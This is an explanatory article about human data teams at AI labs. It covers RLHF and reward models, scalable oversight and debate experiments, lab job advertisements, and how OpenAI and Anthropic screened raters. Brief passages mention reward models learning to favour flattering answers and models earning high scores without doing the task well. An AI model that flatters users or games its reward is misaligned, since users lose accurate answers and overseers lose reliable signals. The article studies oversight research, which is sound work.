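# Human data teams in AI labs: whom they employ, what they do, and whether it is oversight research

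## What human data is, and why social scientists were asked to help

Human data is what people produce so that a developer can train or test an AI model: judgments of the model's answers, demonstrations of good answers, rankings, and grading criteria. The companies that build large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, employ human data teams to design and run its collection. These teams write guidelines on what raters should prefer and how they should settle hard cases. A rater, also called a labeler, annotator, AI trainer or contractor, is anyone paid to judge or write model outputs. Often an outside company, called a vendor, recruits, pays and manages the raters for the lab.

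Two questions about human data teams matter for AI safety. The first is whether most of the labs' behavioral experts (people trained to study human judgment, in fields such as psychology, cognitive science or human-computer interaction) work on these teams. The second is whether the teams run a supply chain for human data or do research on how people can oversee AI. To approach either question, it helps to know what happens to a single judgment after a rater makes it.

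### From one comparison to a trained model

Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates a difference of style with two answers to a user who is panicking about a presentation they have to give tomorrow. One tells the user to practise, get some sleep and stop overthinking it. The other calls the panic a normal reaction and suggests one quick practice run and then some rest. Suppose a rater sees both answers and prefers the gentler one.

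Raters usually record their preference between two answers on a scale. Lambert describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work that doesn't allow ties. Developers commonly reduce the rating to a simple choice between the two answers before they train on it, which discards most of this detail. The resulting preference record contains the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. "Chosen" means only that the rater thought that answer was the better of the two, and both may be wrong.

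Many such records train a reward model, which predicts which answer raters would prefer. Developers usually start from a language model that already follows instructions and add a small layer that outputs a single number, the reward r, for any prompt and answer. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons, connects these numbers to the raters' choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

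The function σ turns any number into a probability. If the reward model gives the gentle answer a 3 and the blunt one a 1, the gap is 2, and σ(2) = 1 / (1 + 0.135) = 0.88. The reward model therefore predicts an 88% chance that a rater will prefer the gentle answer. Because the prediction depends only on the gap, scores of 10 and 8 would give the same result.

Training adjusts the scores to reduce a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's choice. If the gentle answer scores 2 points higher than the blunt one, the penalty is 0.13 when the rater picks the gentle answer and 2.13 when the rater picks the blunt one. In the second case, the adjustment pulls the two scores closer together. The formula doesn't take into account why a rater made a choice, how carefully they made it, or whether it was right. If raters as a group lean towards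 long or flattering answers, the reward model learns to score such answers higher. Lambert lists both tendencies among the biases that can pass from preference data into the finished model.

The last step is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. No rater reads these answers. The reward model is an imperfect substitute for the raters, so developers have to limit how far the language model can drift during this training. They also have to keep collecting comparisons from people, because comparisons work best when the answers come from the current family of models, and older comparisons become less useful.

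RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Lambert lists it alongside fine-tuning on example answers and a newer kind of reinforcement learning for tasks such as mathematics, where answers can be checked automatically. AI models also supply some of the preference judgments, but the leading labs do not publish what share. People still do much of the rest, including writing prompts and devising tasks hard enough to test the best models.

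### When the rater cannot tell

Almost anyone can say which of two replies is kinder, but it is much harder to say which of two long programs has a hidden fault. AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, describes a model that writes code for judges who cannot tell just by reading it whether or how it will run. Scalable oversight means methods that let people judge AI work they could not judge reliably unaided. A method might give the rater an AI assistant, or split a hard question into pieces that a person can check.

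Scalable oversight has two standard definitions, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes both. Dario Amodei and colleagues (2016) defined it as the effective use of a limited amount of human oversight. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, defined it as "supervising systems that potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task". A human data team faces both the shortage of human time in the older definition and the shortage of human competence in the newer one, since it has to ration expert hours and find out when a task is beyond its raters' abilities.

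Bowman and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, also showed how to study the problem with the models then available. They used a design called sandwiching, taken from a proposal by Ajeya Cotra, in which the model is more capable than a typical person at some task but less capable than an expert. Non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without help from experts, who only check the results at the end. For a first trial, the researchers replaced the experts with multiple-choice questions that already had answer keys. Participants who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided.

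The trial was small, with results from four people on each of two tasks, and its results are less clear than the scores make them look. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the data and found that participants who went beyond one turn of conversation were less likely to answer the factual questions correctly. Part of the gain could come from participants answering when they knew the answer and otherwise trusting the machine. This approach stops helping once the machine knows everything the person knows. *Comprehension Audits* found no documented case of a frontier lab using scalable oversight protocols in production.

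### The argument of 2019

Irving and Askell made the case for bringing in social scientists before most of this work began, in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), written while they were at OpenAI. They reasoned that human values are too complicated to write down as rules, so a developer has to ask people a large number of questions and train on the answers. But people have biases, gaps in their knowledge and limited patience, and their answers depend on how a question is put. Developers therefore need to run experiments with people to learn how good the answers are and what would improve them, because better machine learning alone will not show this.

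Their main example was debate, a proposed training method in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a human judge picks the winner. The hope is that honest arguments will be the most convincing, because an opponent can expose a lie. Irving and Askell suspected that this depends on a threshold. Judges who correct a bias when someone points it out would give better verdicts after a debate than before it, but judges who enjoy hearing the bias confirmed would reward the system that confirms it, and training would then make matters worse. Nobody knew which side of the threshold most people were on.

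In 2019 no language model could hold such a debate, so the paper suggested that people play the part of the AI systems in the meantime. In one prototype, two debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge could not see. One debater told the truth and the other lied. They could draw rectangles to show where an ear or a paw was supposed to be, and at the end each could reveal a single pixel. The honest debater won most of the informal games. Irving and Askell distrusted the result, because human liars can give themselves away under quick questioning in a way that an AI system might not.

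They listed seven questions about judges: how well untrained people do, whether a test can identify the good ones, whether skill in one subject carries over to another, whether training helps, which kinds of question people answer well, which rules make a debate easier to judge, and whether groups do better than individuals. They thought most AI safety researchers lacked the background to run experiments on these questions. They wanted people who understood human cognition, behavior and ethics and could design rigorous experiments, and they named experimental psychology, cognitive science, economics, political science and social psychology as likely fields. In a 2018 talk in London, Askell, who trained in philosophy, said that philosophy was less useful for running such studies than people might think.

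OpenAI's *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019), the announcement that accompanied the paper, stated that the company was hiring full-time social science researchers to do this work. A team at OpenAI, with Irving among its main researchers, ran some of the experiments in the second half of 2019, and Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe them in *Writeup*. The team first planned to show written debates to large numbers of workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, but worried about data quality because workers there rushed even after screening. It turned instead to more capable judges who could question the debaters. The debates still didn't work reliably, even when clever and motivated judges spent about an hour on one. Dishonest debaters dodged questions or exploited vague wording. The team then rewrote the rules, using physics puzzles with known answers,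 and aimed for judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time within ten minutes.

Later results were somewhat more encouraging. The speaker in *Empirical Progress on Debate* described hiring half of New York University's debate team and finding that judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer, though only in one domain. Language models can now argue both sides, so the original reason for using human stand-ins has weakened. The questions about judges remain, and AISI's agenda credits Irving and Askell for many of the problems it lists.

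### Oversight research or supply chain

There is a good case that human data teams do what Irving and Askell asked for. In each campaign, meaning one data-collection project from a researcher's request to the delivered dataset, the team must decide who rates, how long they get, whether they may confer, and what help they have. AISI treats the same decisions as open research problems. It asks, for instance, whether to give more weight to confident raters, and whether time to reflect improves ratings enough to justify collecting fewer of them. Irving and Askell thought that aligning a very capable system might take tens of thousands of people and tens of millions of short interactions, with training for the judges and many social scientists to help them judge well. Askell had in mind a vetted and trained pool of judges rather than anonymous crowds. This closely resembles a human data operation.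 Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, including Irving, argue in *AI alignment is a human problem* that human judgments enter at every stage of alignment training and that their cognitive and social properties remain "strikingly under-examined". If so, the staff who handle these judgments every day are better placed than almost anyone to examine them.

The opposing case starts from the daily work. In Lambert's account of buying preference data, a lab first has to find a vendor with spare capacity, and vendors favour customers with big budgets and famous names. The lab and the vendor then agree on a contract and detailed instructions. Work in sought-after fields such as mathematics and coding has to be booked weeks ahead. The data arrives in weekly batches, over perhaps six weeks for a contract of around $500,000, and the lab expects to discard more of the early batches than of the later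 ones. By the fourth or fifth week the model should be visibly improving. Lambert thinks millions of dollars' worth of such data probably never reaches a final model, and calls this a cost of doing business. The lab is paying for a better model by a certain date, and anything it learns about raters is a by-product. Even in research, different organisations can do the two kinds of work. Bowman and colleagues designed their own experiment but left a vendor, Surge AI, to qualify, train and pay the participants.

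Both descriptions can be true of the same office, and job advertisements can only show what a lab hopes to get from the people it hires. To tell research from operations one has to look at particular pieces of work. Four marks help:

1. The work asks a question about human judgment whose answer reaches beyond one dataset.
2. It compares conditions, such as two wordings of a question or two kinds of help for raters.
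3. It checks the judgments against a truth fixed independently of the raters.
4. Its results are open to examination by outsiders.

The first three follow from what Irving and Askell wanted from an experiment. They asked whether the ability to judge carries over to new subjects. They thought a finding that one form of debate beats another would be more likely to hold in future than a claim that either form works. Their first requirement for a task was that the true answers be known. The fourth is ordinary scientific practice, and human data is weak on it. According to Lambert, no open model as of 2026 comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

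Agreement among raters does not satisfy the third mark, because people who share a bias can agree and be wrong. Some questions, such as which reply to a nervous speaker is kinder, have no known answer to check against, and a study of such preferences may be sound research without this mark. Sometimes knowing part of the answer is enough. Irving and Askell gave the example of job applications, where we may not know which applicant deserves a call, but most people would accept that the applicant's name should not decide it. The lack of an independent check is harder to excuse when raters judge facts, code or medical advice.

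One of the experiments by Recchia and colleagues has all four marks. They recruited 192 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and gave them difficult questions that a version of GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time. Half of the participants, chosen at random, read the model's arguments for both possible answers before chatting with it, and the other half went straight to the chat. Reading both sides gave no overall advantage, but it improved accuracy when the model was wrong. The result concerns people who rely on a model they believe is usually right, as many raters do, and the researchers' method is public.

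A campaign that delivers good comparisons on time may have none of these marks. It can still take great skill to write instructions that hundreds of people apply in the same way, or to catch careless work before a reward model is trained on it, and the finished model's users depend on this work being done well.

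## Whom OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind advertise for

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do not publish who works on their human data teams or what those people studied. Job advertisements are the best public substitute, because a lab that wanted psychologists to run its data collection would have good reason to ask for them there. In the advertisements from 2024 to 2026 that are still available online, OpenAI came close to asking for psychologists to do this work once. All three labs also advertised for people with behavioral training to do other work.

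### OpenAI's human data posts

The job closest to what Irving and Askell had in mind is OpenAI's *Human-AI Interaction Specialist*. The company wanted someone with a background in cognitive science, computational linguistics or human-computer interaction to work with its researchers on new ways of collecting human data. The specialist would help design experiments, write instructions for raters and assess how well each round of data collection had worked. They would also run experiments on how particular interventions change the quality of the data, and produce "golden datasets", which are sets of tasks with accepted answers fixed in advance. The specialist would write hiring tests for skilled raters too, which bears on Irving and Askell's question of whether a test can identify good judges.

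As advertised, this job has two of the four marks of research. It compares conditions, and the gold items may provide correct answers to check raters against, if those answers rest on more than other raters' opinions. OpenAI did not mention publishing the results, but it did mention tight timelines, several projects at once and a duty to "do whatever needs to be done to make our models better". It also called the role the first of its kind, about five years after announcing in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that it was hiring full-time social scientists. The advertisement is undated, but OpenAI probably wrote it in the first half of 2024, because it names GPT-4 and the video model Sora but not GPT-4o, which came out in May of that year.

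Most of OpenAI's other human data posts are for people who keep campaigns running. The *Program Manager, Human Data* deals with vendors, gathers requirements from researchers, writes the instructions, and calibrates the raters so that they apply the same standard. One or two years of relevant experience is enough. OpenAI says candidates may be interested in broader topics like safety but should find satisfaction in doing operational tasks well. The *Research Program Manager, Human Data Campaigns* has a more technical version of the job, deciding with researchers how to measure quality and leaving the day-to-day running to program managers and vendors. This post calls for programming in SQL and Python. Neither post calls for any study of human judgment.

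OpenAI advertised for a *Technical Program Manager, Human Data* to recruit expert raters through universities, student groups and its own online community, and to keep them engaged. It listed fundraising, university recruiting and growth marketing as highly relevant experience. By December 2025, OpenAI was also advertising for another program manager on the team, to negotiate deals and work with the legal, procurement and security departments.

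The engineers are harder to classify because some of their work is plainly about method. In *Research Engineer, Human Data*, OpenAI sought someone to develop its methods of human evaluation and measure how well its evaluation techniques work. These questions would be familiar to a psychologist trained in measurement, but OpenAI expected a degree in computer science, machine learning or a related field, and listed a background in human-computer interaction, cognitive science or psychology last among three bonuses. By October 2025 OpenAI was looking for a research engineer to invent new ways to capture and weight explicit feedback. AISI's research agenda also includes the problem of how much weight each rater's judgment deserves. In *Software Engineer, Research*, OpenAI similarly describes the engineers' purpose as taking alignment techniques from experimental ideas to working feedback loops.

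### Anthropic's operations managers

Anthropic's advertisements focus more on operations. In an early advertisement, which had closed by September 2025, Anthropic sought a *Data Operations Manager* to write labeling instructions and training materials, review data, check its quality and handle vendors day to day. Candidates needed to be organised, attentive to detail and experienced with data collection, labeling or analysis. By January 2026 the company had made the job more senior. It now wanted at least three years in operations, consulting, product management or program management, and the main duties were vendor partnerships and data strategy. The manager would still set quality standards, but writing instructions was no longer a listed duty. A bachelor's degree or equivalent experience was enough, and the advertisement didn't mention psychology.

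These managers do support safety research. Anthropic's *Data Operations Manager, Knowledge* (2025) covers data collection for the company's Safeguards team and its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities. The role also serves teams that build the model's skills. This work is valuable to the safety teams, but they may be the ones deciding the research questions.

Anthropic's posting for a *Program Operations Manager, Human Data* describes a large group of outside experts that includes clinical pharmacists, securities lawyers, physicists and philosophers. The manager gives them access to internal systems, answers their questions, reconciles records with the vendor and reports weekly on the program. The weekly reports cover the number of experts, how long new ones take to become productive, the volume of support requests and the range of subjects, but not accuracy or agreement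 among raters. The post calls for four years of experience in program operations, recruiting coordination, vendor management or similar work. A human data program can include many highly educated people and still employ few behavioral experts, because knowing a subject is different from knowing why people make mistakes in it. For example, a pharmacist who knows which drug interactions are dangerous may not know why tired or hurried pharmacists overlook them.

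Anthropic's researchers run experiments with human data before the data goes into preference models, another name for reward models. In its job ad for a *Research Engineer, Reward Models Platform*, the company listed these experiments among the tasks that slow its researchers down. Other tasks on the list are comparing different ways of writing rubrics, the weighted criteria for grading an answer, and finding cases where a model has learned to earn a high score without doing the task well. The engineer builds tools to speed up this work. The researchers belong to the Rewards team and the wider fine-tuning group, so the experiments seem to be run alongside human data operations rather than within them. Anthropic doesn't say in the ad what the experiments measure. They might test whether raters judge better under some conditions, or only whether a batch of data improves the model. Anthropic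 wanted prior research experience and strong Python, conducted every interview in Python, and did not ask for a behavioral background.

### Two meanings of human data at Google DeepMind

In spring 2024 Google DeepMind advertised for a research scientist to join Gemini Human Data. The scientist would collect data from raters, define and monitor quality standards, and use the data to improve the model. The other labs' advertisements mostly divide these tasks among different people. Google DeepMind required a PhD in a subject related to machine learning and experience of training large models. According to the advertisement, the scientist would work with human-computer interaction researchers, quality specialists and experts in language processing, so there was behavioral expertise around the team even though the vacancy did not call for it.

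Google DeepMind's second post with "human data" in its title, *Research Scientist, Human Data, Robotics, DeepMind* (2026), is for a specialist who feeds recordings of human actions, made with or without capture devices, into models that control robots. The lab asks for a PhD in computer science or a related field, or equivalent practical experience, and two years of work on reinforcement learning and imitation learning. A search by job title alone would count this post with the others, although the people recorded demonstrate movements and the job description does not include judging models' answers.

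### Behavioral scientists elsewhere in the labs

Google DeepMind has advertised for a *Senior Psychologist*, though not for a human data team. The role belongs to Responsible Development & Innovation, a group that works on ethical and safety problems in the lab's technology. The lab required a PhD in psychology, education and technology, or a related field, and put particular weight on child development. The psychologist draws up principles for how models should treat people, with attention to mental health, cognitive biases and the needs of children. The psychologist then turns those principles into training datasets and evaluation procedures, which is human data work or very near it.

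Google DeepMind's most demanding advertisement for behavioral research skills is *Organizational AI Researcher, DeepMind* (2026). Applicants need a master's degree in a field such as behavioral science, organizational behavior or human-computer interaction, or equivalent experience. They also need four years' experience designing studies such as randomised trials and field studies. The researcher sets standards for ethics and reproducibility and co-authors papers, whereas none of the OpenAI or Anthropic human data advertisements described above mentions publication. However, the researcher studies how AI affects organizations and passes the findings to the people who build tools and benchmarks, and such research need not examine how people oversee a model.

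Google DeepMind also recruits social scientists and user researchers. Its *Research Scientist, Social Sciences, Post-AGI Research, DeepMind* position is for people who have done AI research and have studied law, political institutions, economics, sociology or relationships between people and AI. Its *UX Researcher Role* (2026) is a one-year contract on a team that prototypes new products and studies how people use them.

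OpenAI and Anthropic ask for training in behavioral science most clearly in jobs that study their own employees. For its *People Research Scientist*, OpenAI asks for experience with psychometrics (the science of measuring mental traits and abilities), surveys and randomised experiments, and prefers an advanced degree in a field such as organizational psychology, quantitative psychology or behavioral economics. Anthropic's *People Research Scientist* tests hypotheses about managers and staff, follows groups of employees over time, and checks that survey questions measure what they are supposed to measure. For a second post of this kind, Anthropic required experience in areas such as selection research or the validation of assessments, which is the study of whether a hiring test predicts who will do well. A human data team needs this knowledge when it chooses raters, but the companies asked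 for it in the staff who study how they hire employees.

| Post | Team | Main duties | Background sought | Base pay | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Human-AI Interaction Specialist | Human Data | Experiments on data quality, instructions, hiring tests for raters | Cognitive science, computational linguistics or human-computer interaction | Not given | Undated, probably early 2024 |
| OpenAI: Research Engineer | Human Data | Model evaluations, methods of human evaluation | Computing degree, Python; psychology a bonus | Not given | Undated, names GPT-4o |
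| OpenAI: Technical Program Manager | Human Data | Recruiting and keeping expert raters | Project management; fundraising or recruiting useful | Not given | Undated, names GPT-4o |
| OpenAI: Program Manager | Human Data | Vendors, instructions, calibrating raters | 1–2 years of relevant experience | $207,000–$230,000 | On OpenAI's site, August 2026 |
| OpenAI: Research Program Manager | Human Data | Planning campaigns, measuring quality | SQL and Python | $239,000–$328,000 | On OpenAI's site, August 2026 |
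| Anthropic: Data Operations Manager | Data operations across research teams | Data strategy, vendors, quality standards | 3+ years in operations, consulting, product or program management | $250,000–$365,000 | On Anthropic's site, January 2026 |
| Anthropic: Program Operations Manager | Human Data | Onboarding and supporting outside experts | 4+ years in operational roles | $270,000–$290,000 | Closed by June 2026 |
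| Anthropic: Research Engineer | Reward Models Platform | Tools for work on reward models, including human data experiments | Research experience, Python | $315,000–$340,000 | Undated |
| Google DeepMind: Research Scientist | Gemini Human Data | Collecting rater data, quality standards, model training | PhD related to machine learning | Not given | Closed 3 June 2024 |
| Google DeepMind: Research Scientist, Human Data | Robotics | Training robot models on recorded human actions | Computer science PhD or equivalent experience | Not given | Posted 22 August 2026 |
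| Google DeepMind: Senior Psychologist | Responsible Development & Innovation | Principles for model behavior, training datasets, evaluations | PhD in psychology or a related field | $174,000–$258,000 | Closed 4 November 2025 |
| Google DeepMind: Organizational AI Researcher | Not named | Trials and field studies of AI in organizations | Master's in behavioral science or similar, or equivalent experience | $232,000–$252,000 | Posted 14 August 2026 |
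| OpenAI: People Research Scientist | People Analytics | Studies of OpenAI's own staff and hiring | Experimental and survey methods; behavioral or statistical degree preferred | $170,000–$220,000 | On OpenAI's site, October 2026 |
| Anthropic: People Research Scientist | People Data Solutions | Studies of Anthropic's own staff and managers | Advanced degree in organizational psychology, behavioral science, statistics or similar | $245,000–$310,000 | Undated |

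Pay is a poor guide to which jobs the labs regard as research. Anthropic's top figure is higher for a data operations manager than for the reward-platform engineer. OpenAI offers its program managers, who may have only a year or two of experience, a higher starting figure than the scientist who runs randomised experiments on its staff. It has also raised its offer for program managers since an earlier listing, which gave a range of $125,000 to $180,000.

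### Why the advertisements give no headcount

One advertisement may lead to one hire, ten or none. Advertisements also record only current vacancies, so teams that filled their posts years ago, or that hire through acquaintances and internal transfers, rarely show up in them. When Anthropic's *Data Operations Manager, Human Data* (2026) appeared in July, the job site listed 408 open roles at the company, and a handful of advertisements out of several hundred cannot show the make-up of a workforce.

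Duplicate listings make the jobs harder to count. Google DeepMind's *Data Scientist, Research, DeepMind* (2026), listed on 13 August, is the Organizational AI Researcher post under another title, and that post appeared again under its own name the next day. OpenAI's *People Data Scientist* has nearly the same list of preferred degrees as the People Research Scientist post, and may be the same job. DeepMind's psychologists are especially hard to count. Google DeepMind's *Senior Psychologist or Sociologist* (2025) was posted in December, after the November 2025 deadline for the earlier listing. A job board then listed Google DeepMind's *Senior Psychologist* (2026) as new in April. Google DeepMind's *Psychologist or Sociologist* is a junior version on a twelve-month contract. The four listings could be for four psychologists, or for one vacancy that the lab struggled to fill.

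Some of the people who handle raters never appear in these advertisements at all, because they work for vendors.

### Degrees and skills

Whether human data teams are the main employer of behavioral expertise depends partly on what counts as expertise. If it means a degree in a behavioral field, the advertisements give little evidence that they are. Among the human data posts in the table, only the Human-AI Interaction Specialist has a behavioral field as its main background, and computational linguistics is an accepted alternative. DeepMind requires psychology, behavioral science or a similar field for work outside its human data teams. Anthropic looks for such degrees in employee research, though both of those posts would also suit a statistician or an economist.

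A supporter of the claim can reply that a team's size matters more than its job requirements. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab has 80 people on human data and one in ten has studied human judgment. Those eight would outnumber two psychologists and three employee researchers elsewhere in the company, even if no human data advertisement had mentioned psychology. A cognitive scientist can apply to be a program manager, and experience running experiments may make them better at the job. The DeepMind advertisement that showed there were human-computer interaction researchers on or around the Gemini team is a reason to take this reply seriously. Nobody outside the labs can confirm it without headcounts by team and training.

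Someone can also have the degree without using the skill, or do work that needs the skill without having the degree. Psychologists learn to write clear instructions and bring raters to a common standard, as OpenAI's program managers do, but someone from a logistics background can learn both on the job. The job leaves out the part of a psychologist's training that covers how to test whether the instructions worked. Without a comparison, a manager who rewrites an unclear instruction and sees agreement rise cannot tell whether another week's practice would have had the same effect. A cognitive scientist hired as a program manager would know that a comparison was needed, but could not set one up if the deadline left no time.

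The researchers who study employees use the full range of behavioral methods, but on colleagues rather than raters. OpenAI would like its People Research Scientist to have experience evaluating decisions that people make with AI systems, which is close to the problem of oversight. Its *People Research Data Scientist, AI Fairness & Bias* tests the AI-assisted systems that the company uses in decisions about staff. Studying how well a recruiter uses an AI recommendation resembles studying how well a rater uses an AI assistant, but the results would go to the personnel department.

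A lab can also advertise a job on a psychological subject without asking for a psychologist. OpenAI's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Personality and Model Behavior* job is on a team that works on emotional intelligence and on how models interact thoughtfully with users, but the company looked for experts in fields such as reinforcement learning and machine learning.

Human data teams probably contain most of the lab jobs in which staff deal with raters' judgments every day, and for most of those jobs the labs look for operations or computing experience. On this evidence, it would be wrong to call these teams the labs' main employer of behavioral experts.

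### The rare job of experimenting on people

Research posts of the kind Irving and Askell called for were scarce from the start. In *Social scientists interested in AI safety should consider doing direct technical AI safety research*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 20 July 2022, Vael Gates guessed, with a question mark, that there were between zero and two such openings a year. The guess was based on a few known employers: OpenAI, which had been hiring in 2019; the research organisation Ought; and DeepMind, which had a single vacancy for someone to help with human experiments. Gates, who has a doctorate in computational cognitive science and had run an experiment with thousands of participants, was close to the ideal candidate for such a post.

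Gates thought that readers had taken the title of the 2019 paper too broadly. In Gates's view, AI safety needed a few researchers who could run experiments on people, program and work with machine learning specialists, and a master's-level economist who had never programmed would not find a job of this kind. An applicant for the DeepMind vacancy told Gates that the early interviews had covered neural networks, coding and algorithms, but not research on human subjects. Later interviews may have covered it, but a psychologist without the computing skills would not have reached them.

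Gates also did not find the work attractive, because many psychologists enter the field to understand how people think, and running people through a copy of an AI experiment has little to do with that. Gates recommended operations, among other alternatives, because it can absorb many people, even though it means moving on from one's training. The human data jobs at Anthropic and OpenAI are now a similar option, and they pay better than most universities do.

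If the estimate had held for the four years after July 2022, there would have been at most eight jobs across the whole field. Nobody seems to have published a newer count. Gates thought the number might grow, and the estimate predates ChatGPT and much of the spending on human data that followed. It also covers only posts for experiments aimed at safety, not the total number of behavioral scientists at the labs. Of the human data posts in the table, the Human-AI Interaction Specialist most resembles the job Gates described, and OpenAI asked for neither a PhD nor programming.

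Published career histories of behavioral scientists on human data teams are just as scarce. The nearest example is Sydney Levine, whose profile is on the website of Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute. Levine earned a psychology doctorate at Rutgers, did postdoctoral research at Harvard and MIT, and became a research scientist at Google DeepMind, where she used the methods of cognitive science to help align AI systems with the variety of human moral values. The profile describes her work as AI safety and does not mention a human data team. She was due to join New York University's psychology department in spring 2026 to run a laboratory on moral cognition and AI safety.

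## Screening raters and measuring agreement: InstructGPT and Anthropic's early assistant

Research papers from 2020 to 2023 contain some of the fullest public accounts of what labs have done with raters, rather than what they advertise for. OpenAI and Anthropic each described a pool of raters at length, and their approaches were nearly opposite. OpenAI tested its raters and coached them to judge as its researchers did. Anthropic chose people mainly for the quality of their conversations with the model and let them decide what a helpful answer was.

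### How OpenAI coached its raters

For OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the vendor Scale AI ran quality control. The raters often disagreed with the researchers. They also liked summaries that copied sentences from the original text, and the trained model copied heavily.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) set out to fix this while training models to summarize Reddit posts. The researchers first compared many summaries themselves, then hired a few raters and talked through the disagreements before writing instructions for a larger group. Recruits came from the freelancing site Upwork and two vendors, and began with paid training on a shared set of summaries. For some pairs, they immediately learned which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept the recruits who worked fast enough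 and agreed with them often enough.

Before reading a post, raters wrote down what they took each summary to mean, because someone who has already read the post may not notice that a summary is ambiguous. They then marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better. Between 10% and 20% of each rater's questions came from a shared pool, so the researchers could compare raters. Most batches also included a comparison of summaries from the same early model with summaries written by people, to catch gradual changes in the raters' standards. The researchers answered questions in a chat room, held office hours, sometimes discussed disagreements with a rater by video call, and dismissed the weakest performers.

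On one subset of the data, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Choosing at random would have produced 50% agreement. Across the whole training set, the researchers estimated their agreement with raters at 73%, ranging from about 65% for the least proficient raters on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. When researchers discussed a comparison, agreement among them rose to about 95%, which may be because they corrected oversights or only because some adopted a colleague's opinion.

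Stiennon and colleagues thank Beth Barnes for help with hiring raters and Geoffrey Irving for early guidance, so people from OpenAI's debate experiments also contributed to this project.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, took a similar approach to a much wider range of tasks. Their model, InstructGPT, was a forerunner of ChatGPT. They hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI after a screening process with four parts:

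1. Candidates flagged sensitive content, and the researchers compared the flags with their own.
2. Candidates ranked several answers to the same prompt, and the researchers compared the ranking with their own.
3. Candidates wrote answers to delicate prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7.
4. Candidates named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech.

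OpenAI included the last question because it wanted a group with broad knowledge but could not legally hire by demographic background. The researchers looked for about 75% agreement on flags and rankings and an average grade of 6 for the written answers. They treated these as soft cutoffs and used their judgment to make the final choice.

Irving and Askell had asked whether a test could identify good judges. OpenAI's test could identify people who agreed with its researchers, which is useful if the researchers are right. To find out whether such people are better judges, OpenAI would have needed questions whose answers didn't depend on its staff's opinions. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had aligned the model to their raters' preferences and their own, and they didn't claim that these were the right people to ask.

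OpenAI also hired a second group from the same vendors without screening them and kept their judgments out of the training data. The screened raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, compared with 77.3% for the unscreened raters. These figures provide no evidence that screening improved agreement, but they don't establish that it reduced agreement either, because the two groups may have judged different material.

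The researchers also used the unscreened group to test whether InstructGPT pleased only the people who had trained it. The new raters preferred it to the older GPT-3 about as often as the training raters had. In a related test, the researchers divided their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of these new raters correctly 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for raters they had been trained on. Preferences therefore carried over well to new people, although all of them were recruited through the same few channels and worked for the same client.

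Raters in this project ranked between four and nine answers at once. Ranking nine answers yields 36 pairs, which makes comparisons cheap to collect, but all 36 depend on how one person read one prompt. To save money, OpenAI paid for only one opinion on most comparisons.

### How Anthropic left its raters alone

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes the data behind a forerunner of Claude. Amanda Askell, who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, co-wrote both this paper and the InstructGPT paper.

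Anthropic invited workers in the United States who held Mechanical Turk's "Masters" qualification to chat with its models. At each turn the worker saw two replies and chose the more helpful and honest one. In a separate task, workers tried to provoke bad behavior and chose the more harmful reply. The researchers vetted only the roughly 20 people who had produced about 80% of the data, reading their conversations for sophistication and variety. Those who did well joined a list of preferred workers, to which Anthropic added people from Upwork. The list grew to about 30 people, and the researchers talked with them every day on Slack, including about hard cases. The researchers never removed anyone for disagreeing with them or with other workers, though they banned a few people whose data was very poor.

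Bai and colleagues had several reasons for this. They were testing a training method and did not want to prescribe what "helpful" and "harmless" mean. They thought human feedback is most useful where people have strong intuitions that are hard to write down as rules. They guessed that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations would also be better judges, and writing is quick to check. They also hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would give as good a return on their money as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset.

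These reasons are plausible, but the researchers describe them as conjectures and hopes, and didn't test them against a more strictly screened pool. The appeal to the crowd is the weakest reason, because when 20 people produce most of the data, the result depends heavily on their habits.

When the researchers later judged about 320 of the comparisons themselves, they agreed with the workers about 63% of the time, which they called poor compared with OpenAI's results. The gap between 63% and 77% doesn't measure the effect of coaching, because conversations on any subject are more varied than summaries of Reddit posts. Bai and colleagues also suspected that their sample was unusually hard, because their reward model did several points worse on it than on the rest of the test data.

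OpenAI's results give Anthropic's approach some support. When Stiennon and colleagues left out the raters who agreed least with others, their reward model did not improve. Raters' low-confidence judgments helped the model less than confident ones, but including them was still better than discarding them.

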